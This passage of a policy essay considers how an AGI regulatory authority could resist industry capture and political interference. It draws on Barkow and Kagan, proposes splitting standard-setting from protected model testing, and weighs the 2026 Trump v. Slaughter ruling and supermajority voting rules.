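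An agency's duties also affect its risk of capture. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe until Congress split those tasks between separate agencies. Barkow explains that agencies with conflicting duties tend to put short-term economic benefits ahead of preventing long-term harm to the public, because the benefits are easier to measure. An AGI authority with a duty to help domestic developers would have the same conflict, even if it hired nobody from those companies.

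An agency that can collect and publish information may also be harder for politicians to overrule quietly. People rarely follow regulation closely, but they may take an interest if the agency can tell them which products are dangerous. If an AGI authority published its test results, outsiders could also see whether it was becoming too lenient.

Barkow would also let other enforcers act when a federal agency doesn't. Before the financial crisis, state attorneys general pursued several subprime mortgage lenders for fraud, until federal regulators stopped them from acting against lenders linked to national banks. States would be more useful against a developer that had broken a clear rule than in cases that required difficult technical judgement, because few could afford their own testing laboratory.

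She supports her case with reasoning and examples, not a statistical comparison of the protections. The Fed's record before 2008 is a reason not to rely too heavily on any of them, because none could make its leaders want stricter rules.

### Which decisions politicians should make

Kagan argues for presidential control, but she would not let presidents displace purely scientific findings or direct prosecutions. She warns that in decisions about particular people or firms, the crudest politics can take over, including personal favours and vendettas. Both limits would affect much of an AGI authority's work, because it would make scientific findings about individual models and direct its enforcement at a handful of companies.

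She does support a strong presidential role when officials must decide how to protect people despite scientific uncertainty. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how much risk the public should accept in return for the model's benefits. Elected officials have a better claim to make that choice, provided they make it openly.

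An AGI authority could divide its decisions accordingly, with elected officials setting the limits that every model must meet and protected examiners deciding whether a particular model meets them. For example, a legislature might ban the release of any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a pathogen. Examiners would then test models and publish their findings, and a minister could not order them to change a result.

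The division wouldn't be complete, because an examiner would still have to decide what counted as substantial help, which is partly a judgement about values. A politician could also write a limit with one company's model in mind. This would be harder if the limits had to apply to every developer, and only to models submitted after the limits were published. Those requirements might delay the response to a new danger, so the law would need an emergency exception with a short time limit and published reasons.

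This approach addresses concerns from both sides of the debate. Barkow worries that industry will use politicians to weaken an agency, which is easiest when politicians can intervene in a single case unnoticed. Kagan worries about agencies that answer to nobody with a national constituency, but here an elected body would still set the most important standards. Developers could lobby over the limits, but they would have to do so before knowing exactly how their next models would perform.

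### What American law now allows

The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, *Trump v. Slaughter*, limits Congress's power to protect an AGI authority's leaders from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the same reasoning probably applies to other commissions that make binding rules or enforce the law against private parties, as an AGI authority would. Justice Elena Kagan was among the three dissenters.

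The Court made its exception for the Federal Reserve in a separate case. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling as narrow and about a governor's chance to argue her case. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Court relied on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition" in upholding its governors' removal protection. A new AI agency would have no such tradition.

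Congress still has other ways to restrain a president. It could require a minimum number of commissioners present before an agency acts, or more than a simple majority for important decisions. Suppose an AGI authority had five commissioners, three from the president's party, and needed four votes to approve a model. At least one commissioner from the other party would have to agree before a developer could release it.

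The effect of such a rule would depend on what happened if the commissioners couldn't agree. If a model needed approval before release, two commissioners could keep a dangerous one off the market, but they could also hold up a safe one. If the authority instead needed four votes to block a release, two commissioners friendly to developers could let every model through. A president could also stop the authority from acting by dismissing enough commissioners, which would halt new releases if approval was required and remove the main check on them if it wasn't.

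The Court left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials from dismissal by the president. Until it decides, an American AGI authority can't count on job protection for its examiners, who would need it most to decide cases without political interference. Congress could reduce the damage by requiring the authority to publish each examiner's findings before its leaders decide whether to approve the model. The public would then have the findings even if the president later dismissed the examiner.
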